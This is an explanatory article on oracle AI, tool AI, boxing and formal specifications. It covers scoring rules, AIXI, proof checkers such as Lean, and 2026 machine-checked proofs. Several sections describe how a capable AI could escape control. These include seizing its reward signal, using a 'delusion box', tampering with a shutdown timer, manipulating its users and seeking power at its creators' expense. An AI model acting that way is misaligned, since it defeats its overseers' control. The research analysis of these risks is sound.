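# Oracle AI, tool AI and containment as safety strategies, and what formal specifications add to them

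## What oracles, tools, boxes and formal specifications are

Oracle AI, tool AI and containment are proposals for getting useful work out of a very capable AI without trusting its goals. An oracle AI only answers questions. A tool AI computes and displays options or plans and leaves every action to a person. A contained, or "boxed", AI can affect the world only through a few channels that its operators control. Researchers have argued over these designs since at least 2005, mostly about systems that would far exceed human ability. The designs look strongest where someone can write down what the system must do as a formal specification, a statement in mathematics or code exact enough for a machine to check.

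Oracles, tools, boxes and formal specifications all respond to the risk that a capable AI system will achieve goals other than the ones its makers intended. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of an AI rewarded for human smiles. A capable enough system could find ways to produce smiles that nobody had in mind. It could also draw the boundary of "smile" somewhere unexpected, so that a microscopic smiley face counts. Even a system that optimized strongly for real happiness could sacrifice everything else that people value. Adding the missing values one at a time is not an obvious fix, because nobody has the full list.

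People also disagree about what belongs on the list, and Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) uses that disagreement to argue for oracles. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each put different values into an autonomous AI they considered safe, but they could all accept the same description of a safe oracle, which stays confined and answers accurately. Armstrong uses length of description as a rough measure of difficulty and concludes that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe general AI. This conclusion depends on someone being able to state "stays confined and answers accurately" both briefly and exactly, and much of the later dispute is about whether anyone can.

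### Goals, rewards and two kinds of control

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 1 if the parcel arrives by noon and 0 otherwise. The robot compares routes by expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. It prefers a route with a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time (expected utility 0.9) to one with a 70 per cent chance (0.7), even if the first runs through somebody's flower bed, because damage to flower beds doesn't affect its utility.

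Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a number, called a reward, for its behaviour and adjusting it so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. A quiz program that receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one will gradually give more right answers, or more of whatever else the marker scores as right. Armstrong points out that teaching a system to be safe this way is much easier than spelling out a utility function with the same effect, but it is much harder to verify what the resulting system is doing.

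An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any aim. The delivery robot cannot deliver with a flat battery or after someone has switched it off, so staying charged and staying on both serve its purpose, although nobody wrote either goal into it. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to give superhuman answers to questions must also have such subgoals, including acquiring information, choosing efficient methods and improving its own code. He thinks people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless to them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, raised a related worry with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Tallinn argued that the process of calculating an answer has to be safe too, or the system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check the answer.

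Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by fencing off the flower bed. Motivation control shapes what it aims at, for example by rewriting the robot's utility function so that crushed flowers lower the score. Armstrong adds a looser group of checks meant to catch misbehaviour early, such as verifying a random sample of answers after the system gives them. He thought people already had a good idea of how to control capability and expected larger gains from work on motivation, where even partial progress would help.

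### Three restrictions and two contrasts

An oracle is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) uses essentially this definition, which restricts the system's outputs but not its internal design. According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle might be a program with nothing resembling aims, or a full agent whose makers have left it no means of acting except its answers. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle that outperforms every human at arithmetic.

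A tool AI calculates which action to take but does not carry it out. Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool explains the calculation to a user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent is therefore a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome, and a programmer who can separate the choosing from the carrying out can replace the agent with a tool.

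Bostrom defines a tool differently, by its internal design. A participant in the discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014) quotes his definition as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". The two definitions conflict over a program that searches an enormous space of plans for the one that best achieves an objective and then prints it. This program is clearly a tool under Karnofsky's definition, but Bostrom's concern, as the same discussion presents it, was that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. Karnofsky's test is easier to apply, since an observer can see whether a person decides if a plan is carried out but cannot easily see whether a program has goals.

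Boxing restricts the channels between a system and the world. Armstrong describes the minimum as reducing the system's means of influencing the world, through physical measures, such as giving it no manipulators, and informational ones, such as allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Any kind of system can be boxed, and an oracle can be left unboxed. For example, a robot arm can operate inside a sealed laboratory, and a public search engine answers questions with hardly any confinement. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that writers often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the two subjects as one.

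Bostrom compares oracles and tools with two more ambitious types, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of open-ended and possibly long-range goals. A reader of Grace's notes offered industrial robots and automated trading systems as modest present-day examples. The difference between the two types is small, because a genie given a broad enough command has as much to decide as a sovereign. Either could also describe what it is about to do before doing it. Bostrom sees little point in a genie under heavy physical containment, because its owners could instead deny it physical access and ask it for blueprints.

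| Type | What it does | Where the restriction falls |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Outputs |
| Tool | Computes and displays options or plans | Who acts: a person takes every action |
| Boxed system | Whatever its permitted channels allow | Channels |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits | Timing and task: it acts only on command |
| Sovereign | Acts on open-ended goals | No restriction in the definition |

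Bostrom also holds that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ more as approaches to control than in what they could ultimately achieve. Their ranking by safety is less obvious than it looks, partly because some types leave a great deal to a single person. Grace sorts them by how goal-directed the system is and how much continuing say people have in what it does. She observes that these tend to substitute for each other, because either the system or people must supply the direction. Oversight can also slow the work. A daily check has little effect on a system that does countless tasks in between, but if a person has to understand and approve every internal decision, the system can work only at human speed.

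### What makes a specification formal

A formal specification for a program that sorts numbers might require that, given a list x, it return a list y such that y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ and y contains exactly the entries of x, each the same number of times. A computer can test whether any output meets this specification, and for many sorting programs it can check a proof that every possible output will. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification. A formal specification can therefore be unambiguous and still fail to describe what its author wanted.

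In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (2005) sketched a goal for an oracle. The system should find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, by moving electrons in certain circuits and consulting certain sources, and print the result on ten pages. A person understands this at once, and Bostrom argued that it seems far easier to specify than a goal of remaking the world in line with humanity's considered wishes. But only the time limit and the page count are close to being formal. "Most accurate" needs a measure, and the clause about circuits has to exclude every other physical effect.

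Yudkowsky objected to that kind of clause. Suppose the designers assign infinitely negative utility to any effect the system has on the world except through its answers. The computer's hard drive spins, and its moving parts exert a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. Every option therefore breaks the rule and scores minus infinity, so the utility function cannot rank them. He conceded that the infinite penalty was a silly version of the proposal. A finite penalty, or a threshold below which effects do not count, would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to define which effects matter, in terms that hold for a system that may classify the world quite differently from its designers.

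Armstrong, who favours oracles, has the same problem. A rule about what "the oracle" may do has to cover the physical machine, copies of its code, slightly modified copies, other programs that behave the same way, and collections of subprograms that together would behave like it. Unlike the numbers and lists in the specification of a sorting program, "itself", "effect" and "accurate answer" are not already mathematical objects. This is the main reason formal methods can be applied to some uses of a capable system much sooner than others.

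### Hard cases

Karnofsky uses Google Maps as his model of a tool. It scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the user change the settings or ignore the advice. It is also an oracle, because it only displays routes. It is less clear whether it has a goal. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 16*, one participant suggested that its goal concerns the pixels on the user's screen and that it is completely indifferent to everything else. Another replied that if everything has goals, having goals cannot be what makes a system dangerous. Karnofsky had granted that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, but denied that such a function drives Google Maps.

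Grace distinguishes a machine that selects descriptions for their accuracy from one that selects them for their effect on the world. An ordinary route planner picks the route that its model rates best. A third participant imagined a later version that sends drivers along different roads to reduce congestion and learns from tracking where they go. People still do all the driving, so the planner remains a tool by Karnofsky's test. But the learning process now favours recommendations by their effects on drivers, including effects that no one thought to score, such as accidents.

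A stock-picking adviser raises a different problem. Suppose its client buys every share it recommends without reading the reasons. The program is a tool by definition, because the client places each order and could refuse. But the benefit of a tool was supposed to come from a person's judgement, and this client doesn't use any. The code would be the same if the client studied the analysis and rejected half the tips. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, expected this to become normal with very capable systems. The commenter thought that following driving directions is probably fine, but that most of the value would lie in large, complicated plans that people carry out without really understanding them.

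A chatbot that returns only text is an oracle. A coding assistant can use the same kind of model, but it also has software that runs the code in the model's replies, which lets it edit files or send messages. That makes the whole system an agent. It resembles a genie if it stops after each request, and comes closer to a sovereign if it has a standing instruction, such as to keep a website running. Either way, it is boxed if the code runs on an isolated machine rather than one with an open internet connection.

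In an exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky proposed a two-line program that computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. Tallinn answered that such a system is inherently unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it. The master repeatedly asks the oracle which data to send across the internet to push some measurable quantity in a chosen direction, then sends whatever comes back. Together they form a powerful optimiser, even though the master contributes no intelligence and the oracle only answers questions. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain power than about someone connecting it to a master program, a step he thought neither easy nor tempting for a reasonable user.

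The temptation may be more ordinary than that. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said it is routine to give a script the power to act, with as little human input as possible, soon after it proves reliable at answering a question. The oracle's code would be the same before and after this step. "Oracle", "tool" and "agent" therefore describe a program together with its surroundings, and a guarantee that a system will remain an oracle has to cover what happens to its answers.

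### How the terms arose

*Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, credits the name "oracle" to Bostrom. The term was already familiar by December 2005, when Michael Wilson, a contributor to the same mailing list, called the oracle Bostrom's preferred option, which Bostrom thought was perhaps too strong. Wilson considered an oracle much easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous, because anyone who asks it for a plan lets it reshape the world through them. Karnofsky developed the idea of a tool in his 2011 exchange with Tallinn and published it under that name in May 2012. He complained that writers on oracles, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, assumed an agent trapped in a box. Judging from ordinary software, he thought a system could be useful without any driving motive.

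*Thinking inside the box* appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* the following month. It examines and criticises a range of methods for controlling an oracle, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That is reasonable if it compares a system with the same system given more ways to act, because removing abilities closes off some routes to harm. It is weaker as a practical forecast, since people might rely on an oracle more heavily than on a system they feared. Armstrong himself lists dependence on the oracle among the risks.

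How much safety any of these designs can deliver depends on whether anyone can specify the task well enough to tell a correct answer, or a permitted action, from a wrong one. It also depends on whether designers can set incentives so that the system gains nothing by steering the people who read its answers, and on whether everyone else can rely on the operators, who choose the questions, judge the replies and decide what to connect to the machine. Bostrom's 2005 message raised the concern about operators, saying that whoever could put questions to an oracle would be in a very powerful position. He wrote that a wise asker might use it to make later steps safer, but an unwise one might ask something dangerous.

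## Writing down what counts as a good answer

In plain English, a planning oracle shows people plans. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) restates this as a procedure that a program could follow. The program would have to model the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Spelling out the procedure raises questions that are easy to miss in the English description, such as which beliefs matter and how the program finds "the user" inside its own model. Yudkowsky argues for exact specification because someone with the right training can inspect an exact definition, work out what a system that satisfied it would do, and find the faults before anyone builds it.

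His main example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky says that a specialist who reads the equations can see that such an agent would try to take control of the channel that delivers its rewards. The equations also place the agent outside its environment, so it might drop an anvil on its own head without expecting harm. Thirteen years later, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state the second kind of failure formally and prove that it occurs, which nobody could attempt for an agent described only as "a helpful assistant".

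Karnofsky preferred experimenting to developing a theory of safety first. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, he imagined a workable approximation of AIXI that computes a policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no code for carrying it out. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then act on it. He thought this would be faster and safer, and ordinary software development supports him. But testing finds faults only in the cases that somebody tries. A proof can also cover untried cases, including ones where the first failure would be irreversible, though it is only as good as the definition it starts from. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that most goals that look plausible at first would be fatal even if someone proved that a system would keep them, so most of the work lies in choosing the right thing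 to prove.

### Forecasts

For a forecast of a yes-or-no event, a short formula called a scoring rule covers most of what a questioner wants. It turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the example of the quadratic or Brier score, which penalizes a reported probability p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

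Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. The expected penalty for reporting p is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². An honest report of 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For any report, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², so it increases as the report moves away from the honest answer in either direction.

A rule can look just as reasonable but reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between p and y. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.3 for reporting certainty, so a forecaster who wants a good score will always claim to be sure. Simple arithmetic is enough to find this fault before anyone trains a forecaster on the rule.

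The idea extends from yes-or-no events to any measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a family of proper rules for such quantities. Each rule is built from a smooth curve g, which can be any that bends upwards everywhere, and gives a forecaster who answers o a reward of g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o), where g′ is the slope of the curve. The expected reward is the height, at the expected value of F, of the tangent to the curve at o. A tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the expected reward is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. Setting g(o) = o² gives the quadratic rule, apart from a term that the forecaster cannot influence.

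A proper rule rewards honesty, but it cannot supply knowledge. A forecaster with no idea about the weather will honestly report 0.5 and take a penalty of 0.25. The formula also needs somebody to provide the outcome as a number, and it assumes that the forecast doesn't alter the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their questions to ones that people can specify fully enough for an automatic system to score the answers. They point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, whenever the system has to score the answer, somebody tries the treatment and reports the result. Somebody also has to decide beforehand whether "work" means a smaller tumour after six months or a patient alive after five years. The scoring formula is the same for both versions, but an oracle could give them very different answers.

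### Explanations

Most questions people would want to ask an oracle don't have numerical answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom find a trade-off in rewarding an oracle for "informative accuracy". If the measure punishes every inaccuracy, the oracle does best by answering "undetermined" to everything, because almost any statement short enough to read is slightly wrong. Requiring a definite, readable answer forces the oracle to simplify, and it may oversimplify. A good measure would therefore have to distinguish acceptable simplification from distortion. These are human concepts that depend on what the reader already knows and wants to find out, and the paper concludes that defining them is about as hard as building general intelligence.

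A full account of how an aeroplane's wing holds it up would describe the motion of the air around the entire wing, and would be useless to most people who ask. One short answer is that the wing pushes air down and the air pushes the wing up. Another is that air passing over the top has further to travel and must speed up to rejoin the air below. Physics teachers accept the first but often have to correct the second, because nothing makes the two streams of air meet again. Both answers leave out nearly everything, so counting omissions or missing decimal places would not distinguish the acceptable answer from the wrong one.

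Yudkowsky finds the same difficulty with explanations of plans. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the complete answer to "why?" was a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. A designer could require that plans be understandable, but would then have to specify what the user should understand. Yudkowsky imagines two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house, only one of which destroys her music collection. A useful description would mention that loss, but every action has a vast number of consequences, and an oracle that listed them all would never finish. When people ask about "the effects", they mean the effects they care about, so a measure of informative accuracy already contains part of the description of human values that an oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

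The comparison with general intelligence needs updating, because chatbots now routinely produce serviceable simplified explanations. They learned to do this from human writing and human ratings, without anyone writing down a definition of distortion for them. A developer could use such a model to judge an oracle's answers, and might get good results. But the developer would lose the advantage that made exact specification attractive, because nobody can inspect a learned judge and derive which bad answers it would pass.

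### Places, clocks and changes of physics

Rules about where a system may be and when it must stop still require a definition of the system, even though they seem to avoid these human concepts by referring to a physical region ("stay in the box") or a length of time ("stop after an hour"). Defining the system is difficult because, as Armstrong pointed out, the definition has to cover copies and modified versions of the program.

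The region is harder to define than it looks. If a designer defined the box by coordinates relative to the Sun, the machine would be outside it within a second, because the Earth moves along its orbit at about 30 kilometres per second. Defining the box by the walls of a room is better, but then the rule has to cover what happens if the walls move and what may cross them, since heat, sound and radio waves all leave the room while the computer stays where it is.

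A rule that limits a system to one hour must specify how the hour is measured. If the rule refers to the computer's internal clock, resetting that clock extends the hour. If it refers to physical time, the designer can use the international definition of the second, which counts oscillations of the radiation from caesium atoms, but the system then has to connect that definition to something it can observe. The designer must also decide whether a process that the system started in minute 59 may continue after minute 60. Engineers can easily avoid much of this by putting a timer on the power supply, which works whether or not the system has any concept of an hour. But the timer is only capability control, so a system whose goals were better served by running longer would still have a reason to interfere with it.

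Suppose a designer defines a good answer in the terms of one physical theory, and the system later adopts a better theory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" to mean the model of the world in which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. If the agent replaces that model, a goal that referred to things in the old one may have no definite meaning in the new one. The agent then needs a way to translate the goal before it can plan.

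For example, a designer might forbid every particle in the machine from crossing a certain surface. This rule is clear in classical physics, where each particle has a position. In quantum mechanics, a particle generally has no exact position before a measurement, and it usually has some tiny probability of being found beyond any given surface. A strict reading of the rule therefore rules out every option equally, much as the infinite penalty did in Yudkowsky's example of the spinning hard drive, while a looser reading depends on a threshold that the designer never chose. The designer could instead force the system to keep judging its behaviour by classical physics. The rule would then keep its meaning, but it would not cover effects that classical physics cannot describe.

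People went through the same change of physics and still knew what it means to be in a room. They had never defined rooms in terms of particles, and they adjusted the details as they went, guided by what the idea was for. A formal rule has only its wording, so the designer has to supply a method of adjustment in advance. De Blanc suggests some methods and tries them on examples, but presents the problem as still lacking a well-defined procedure.

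### AIXI and its reward channel

AIXI is an exactly defined agent, but its definition does not solve the problem of specifying what people intend it to do. Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that, except in special cases, nobody knows an agent's utility function or environment in advance. He proposed AIXI to handle both unknowns. It learns about the environment from experience and receives rewards instead of being given an explicit utility function.

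The agent and its environment interact in numbered cycles, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating these observations and rewards, and eliminates a program as soon as its output conflicts with what has actually arrived. Short programs count for more, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI then follows the policy p, a rule for choosing actions, that has the highest value of

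V(p) = Σ 2⁻ˡ × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over all programs that still fit the history. Each program has length l, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards it would produce from the present cycle k to the last cycle m if the agent followed p. Hutter writes the same calculation one cycle at a time, alternating between choosing the best action and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although some agents do better in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter designed a limited version that is computable, but its running time doubles with each extra bit of length allowed in the programs it considers. Researchers can still use AIXI to test what a definition implies, because the test does not require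 building it.

Suppose a teacher presses a button to send a reward of 1 whenever the agent has done something useful. The formula represents the reward only as a number, r. Two programs could then fit everything the agent has seen, one in which the reward depends on whether the teacher is satisfied and one in which it depends on the signal from the button. Their predictions differ only if the agent finds a way to produce the signal without the teacher. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that its teachers were satisfied by the reward being sent, and that no observation can refute this. The agent would then have a reason to take over the signal.

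Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* analyses when an agent would use a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets it rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, let 1 be the highest possible reward, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent gets full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent with an r̄ of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists, and one with an r̄ of 0.8 will do so by 83 per cent. Raising r̄ delays the switch but prevents it only if r̄ reaches the maximum of 1.

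The same paper covers agents that resemble oracles more closely. One aims only to predict its next input, and it uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Another has a goal defined in terms of its observations, and it fabricates those observations once this is quicker than doing the work. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has no lasting use for the box, because inputs it wrote itself teach it nothing new. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, which Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes are not complete proofs. For the reward maximiser, though, the inequality is short enough to check.

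Hutter's published view has changed. In 2012 he listed questions about an AIXI robot living among people, including whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward and whether it would hack its reward system. He answered "likely no" to the hacking question because, as with taking drugs, an early death would reduce long-term reward. The drug comparison works only if hacking harms the agent's chances of survival. Ring and Orseau argue that under certain conditions an agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, since it only needs to stay intact to keep collecting the maximum reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter, says that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

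This argument applies to a system only to the extent that it chooses actions for the reward they bring and understands how the reward reaches it. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that AIXI's difficulties are not universal, and that the lesson was to look much harder at an equation before trusting that it does what one wants. Far simpler machines can also satisfy the letter of a specification without fulfilling its intention. Ring and Orseau mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which its designers hope will make it explore. It soon learns to drive in circles, which earns a perfect score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hypothetical self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They separate cases like this, where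 the agent corrupts the information used to calculate the reward, from cases where it alters the calculation itself.

An obvious repair is to define utility over the world instead of the reward signal. Hibbard proposes a version in which the agent infers a model of its environment from its observations, and its utility depends on what is in the model. This removes the direct benefit of false inputs, but someone must now specify which part of an inferred model corresponds to a parcel or a satisfied teacher, which is de Blanc's problem again. Yudkowsky reduced it to a toy challenge set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can form small moving patterns called gliders. The task, which he called unsolved in 2012, was to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to make gliders, without telling it in advance how to represent its world.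 Wyeth and Hutter have since extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions that users can specify. Those functions assign values to histories of actions and perceptions, which widens the choice of goals but leaves open how to tie a goal to something outside the agent's perceptions.

The extension also exposes a choice that was implicit in the original formula. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and someone must decide what that means. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a one-in-two chance each time that the interaction ends. Rewards are weighted by a half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on. Under the standard formula, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. A common alternative is to rescale the probabilities so that they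 always add up to 1, which removes the chance of ending from the calculation. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 2, so the agent chooses it every time despite the risk.

### Narrow technical domains

Many of these difficulties disappear if the question is purely mathematical. Hutter observed in 2003 that with unlimited computing power, perfect chess would become trivial but driving a car would not, because even defining good driving is hard. The goal of a Rubik's Cube, like that of chess, is easy to define. By Yudkowsky's account, it took about 30 years of mathematics and computing to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, yet anyone can check a solution by turning the cube. A discovery in physics would not change what counts as solved, and the answer needs no simplification for the reader. The same is true of mathematical proofs, which a small program can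 check.

Karnofsky thought narrowness has benefits well beyond mathematics. Google Maps has limited inputs and calculates in ways no user could follow, but it still makes good predictions about real roads and displays them clearly. Its developers achieved this by trying versions and improving them. Yudkowsky replied that a route planner is far simpler than a mind, and that programs soon become hard to interpret. His example was the entry that blended 107 algorithms to win Netflix's million-dollar contest for predicting film ratings. Karnofsky suspected its makers had good tools for seeing why it recommended what it did, though neither he nor Yudkowsky gave evidence about this. Iteration works for maps largely because wrong turns are easy to notice and correct. Developers can leave "a good route" partly undefined because drivers will complain about bad ones. The success of maps is therefore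 much weaker evidence that iteration would work for questions whose wrong answers nobody would recognise.

One person in the same discussion cited cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software as cases where developers already try to establish safety before release, as Yudkowsky wanted. Another pointed out that an encryption scheme can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked its security proof. The proof may assume a reliable source of random numbers that the hardware doesn't provide. It may also ignore how long a real processor takes to run the calculation, which an attacker can use to work out the key. In such cases the theorem is still true, but it describes an idealised machine. Specifications for physical systems have this difficulty from the start.

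Narrowing the task also helps more with defining a good answer than with controlling the system's motives. When people use a specification as a test, they can reject an illegal chess move or an invalid proof whatever the system was aiming at. But if a designer turns the test result into a reward, a general reward maximiser has the same incentive to control the reward signal as before, even though the rules of chess are exact. Hutter gives +1 for winning a game of chess as one example of a reward. An ordinary chess program doesn't pose this problem because it represents only the board, whereas a general system asked to play chess could also consider the wire that reports the result.

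## Asking only for answers that can be checked

Operators need to trust an oracle far less if it has to prove its answers. They write a theorem in a formal language and ask for a proof, and a small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. An oracle with bad motives could withhold a proof or send a faulty one, but it could not get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker works. This protection does not depend on the oracle's goals, which makes it the strongest case for combining an oracle with a formal specification. Nobody has to read the proof, so its wording cannot mislead anyone. Rute (2025) sketched an arrangement like this on the discussion forum of Lean, a widely used proof checker, with one party writing the theorem and an untrusted agent supplying the proof.

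The arrangement is useful because, as with the Rubik's Cube, checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. If any of ten rules could apply at each step of a proof, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps, but a checker only has to go through the one it is given. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recalls a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel told John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their yes-or-no questions to machines. Whether such a general method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open. An oracle doesn't need one, since it can search with insight or a great deal of computing power and the checker's job stays the same.

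### How a proof checker works

Many programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and reject a program that multiplies a number by a word. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and applying it to a proof of something else is a type error. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking types, which requires no judgement.

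For example, Lean can build the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). To check that 2 + 2 = 4, Lean applies the second rule twice and the first rule once, which turns 2 + 2 into S(S(2)), the same object as 4.

People and AI systems write long proofs as short commands, such as one to simplify an expression, and a large body of software expands these into complete proofs. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), this software and Lean's mathematical library run to millions of lines, any of which could contain a mistake. Lean therefore passes each finished proof to a separate core program, the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that the kernel handles only a very simple language and that trust in a proof rests on the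 kernel alone. A mistake elsewhere should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created an early proof checker. An oracle fits easily into this design as another untrusted source of proofs.

### A proposal for mathematics oracles

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed working first on oracles that only do mathematics. Their primitive example of such an oracle is a computer algebra system, software such as Mathematica or Maple that solves equations and simplifies formulas. These systems are fast but sometimes wrong. One that they tested gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n = −1; the correct answer in that case is ln x. In another example, the software gives x = 1 as the solution of an equation that is undefined at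 x = 1, because one component simplified a fraction before another solved the equation.

Theorem provers have the opposite strengths. Their steps are sound, but they were weak at algebra when Sarma and Hay wrote their paper. It describes a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The prover Isabelle set up the induction, which shows that if the claim holds for one number it holds for the next, and Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵. Neither program could have finished the proof alone. But the combination is less trustworthy than Isabelle by itself, unless Isabelle also proves each of Maple's simplifications. Rebuilding computer algebra on top of a prover would achieve this, but it would mean redoing many hundreds of person-years of work. Sarma and Hay suggest an easier measure, which is to mark the steps that rely on computer algebra and give each a rough level of confidence.

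They warn that a superintelligent general oracle could manipulate its user, and they repeat the standard precautions: physical confinement, restricted answers, simulated worlds and resetting the system after each question. A mathematics oracle is not dangerous in itself, but a larger AI system that contains one might exploit its faults to give answers that are hard to verify and serve a plan hidden from its users. Even without such a plan, an early error can spread through a long calculation. Removing the oracle's faults would leave the larger system with fewer weaknesses to exploit.

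Sarma and Hay thought that question-answering systems built on language processing were poor candidates for rigorous analysis, because their designs varied so much and changed so fast. But the mathematics oracles that arrived in 2026 were language models, which nobody can analyse rigorously either. They were usable because a proof checker, the other half of Sarma and Hay's proposal, could verify their proofs, and the validity of a checked proof does not depend on how the system that produced it works.

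### Machine-checked results of 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are enormous sums, but there is a fast way to calculate the determinant. The theorem implies that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent over ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

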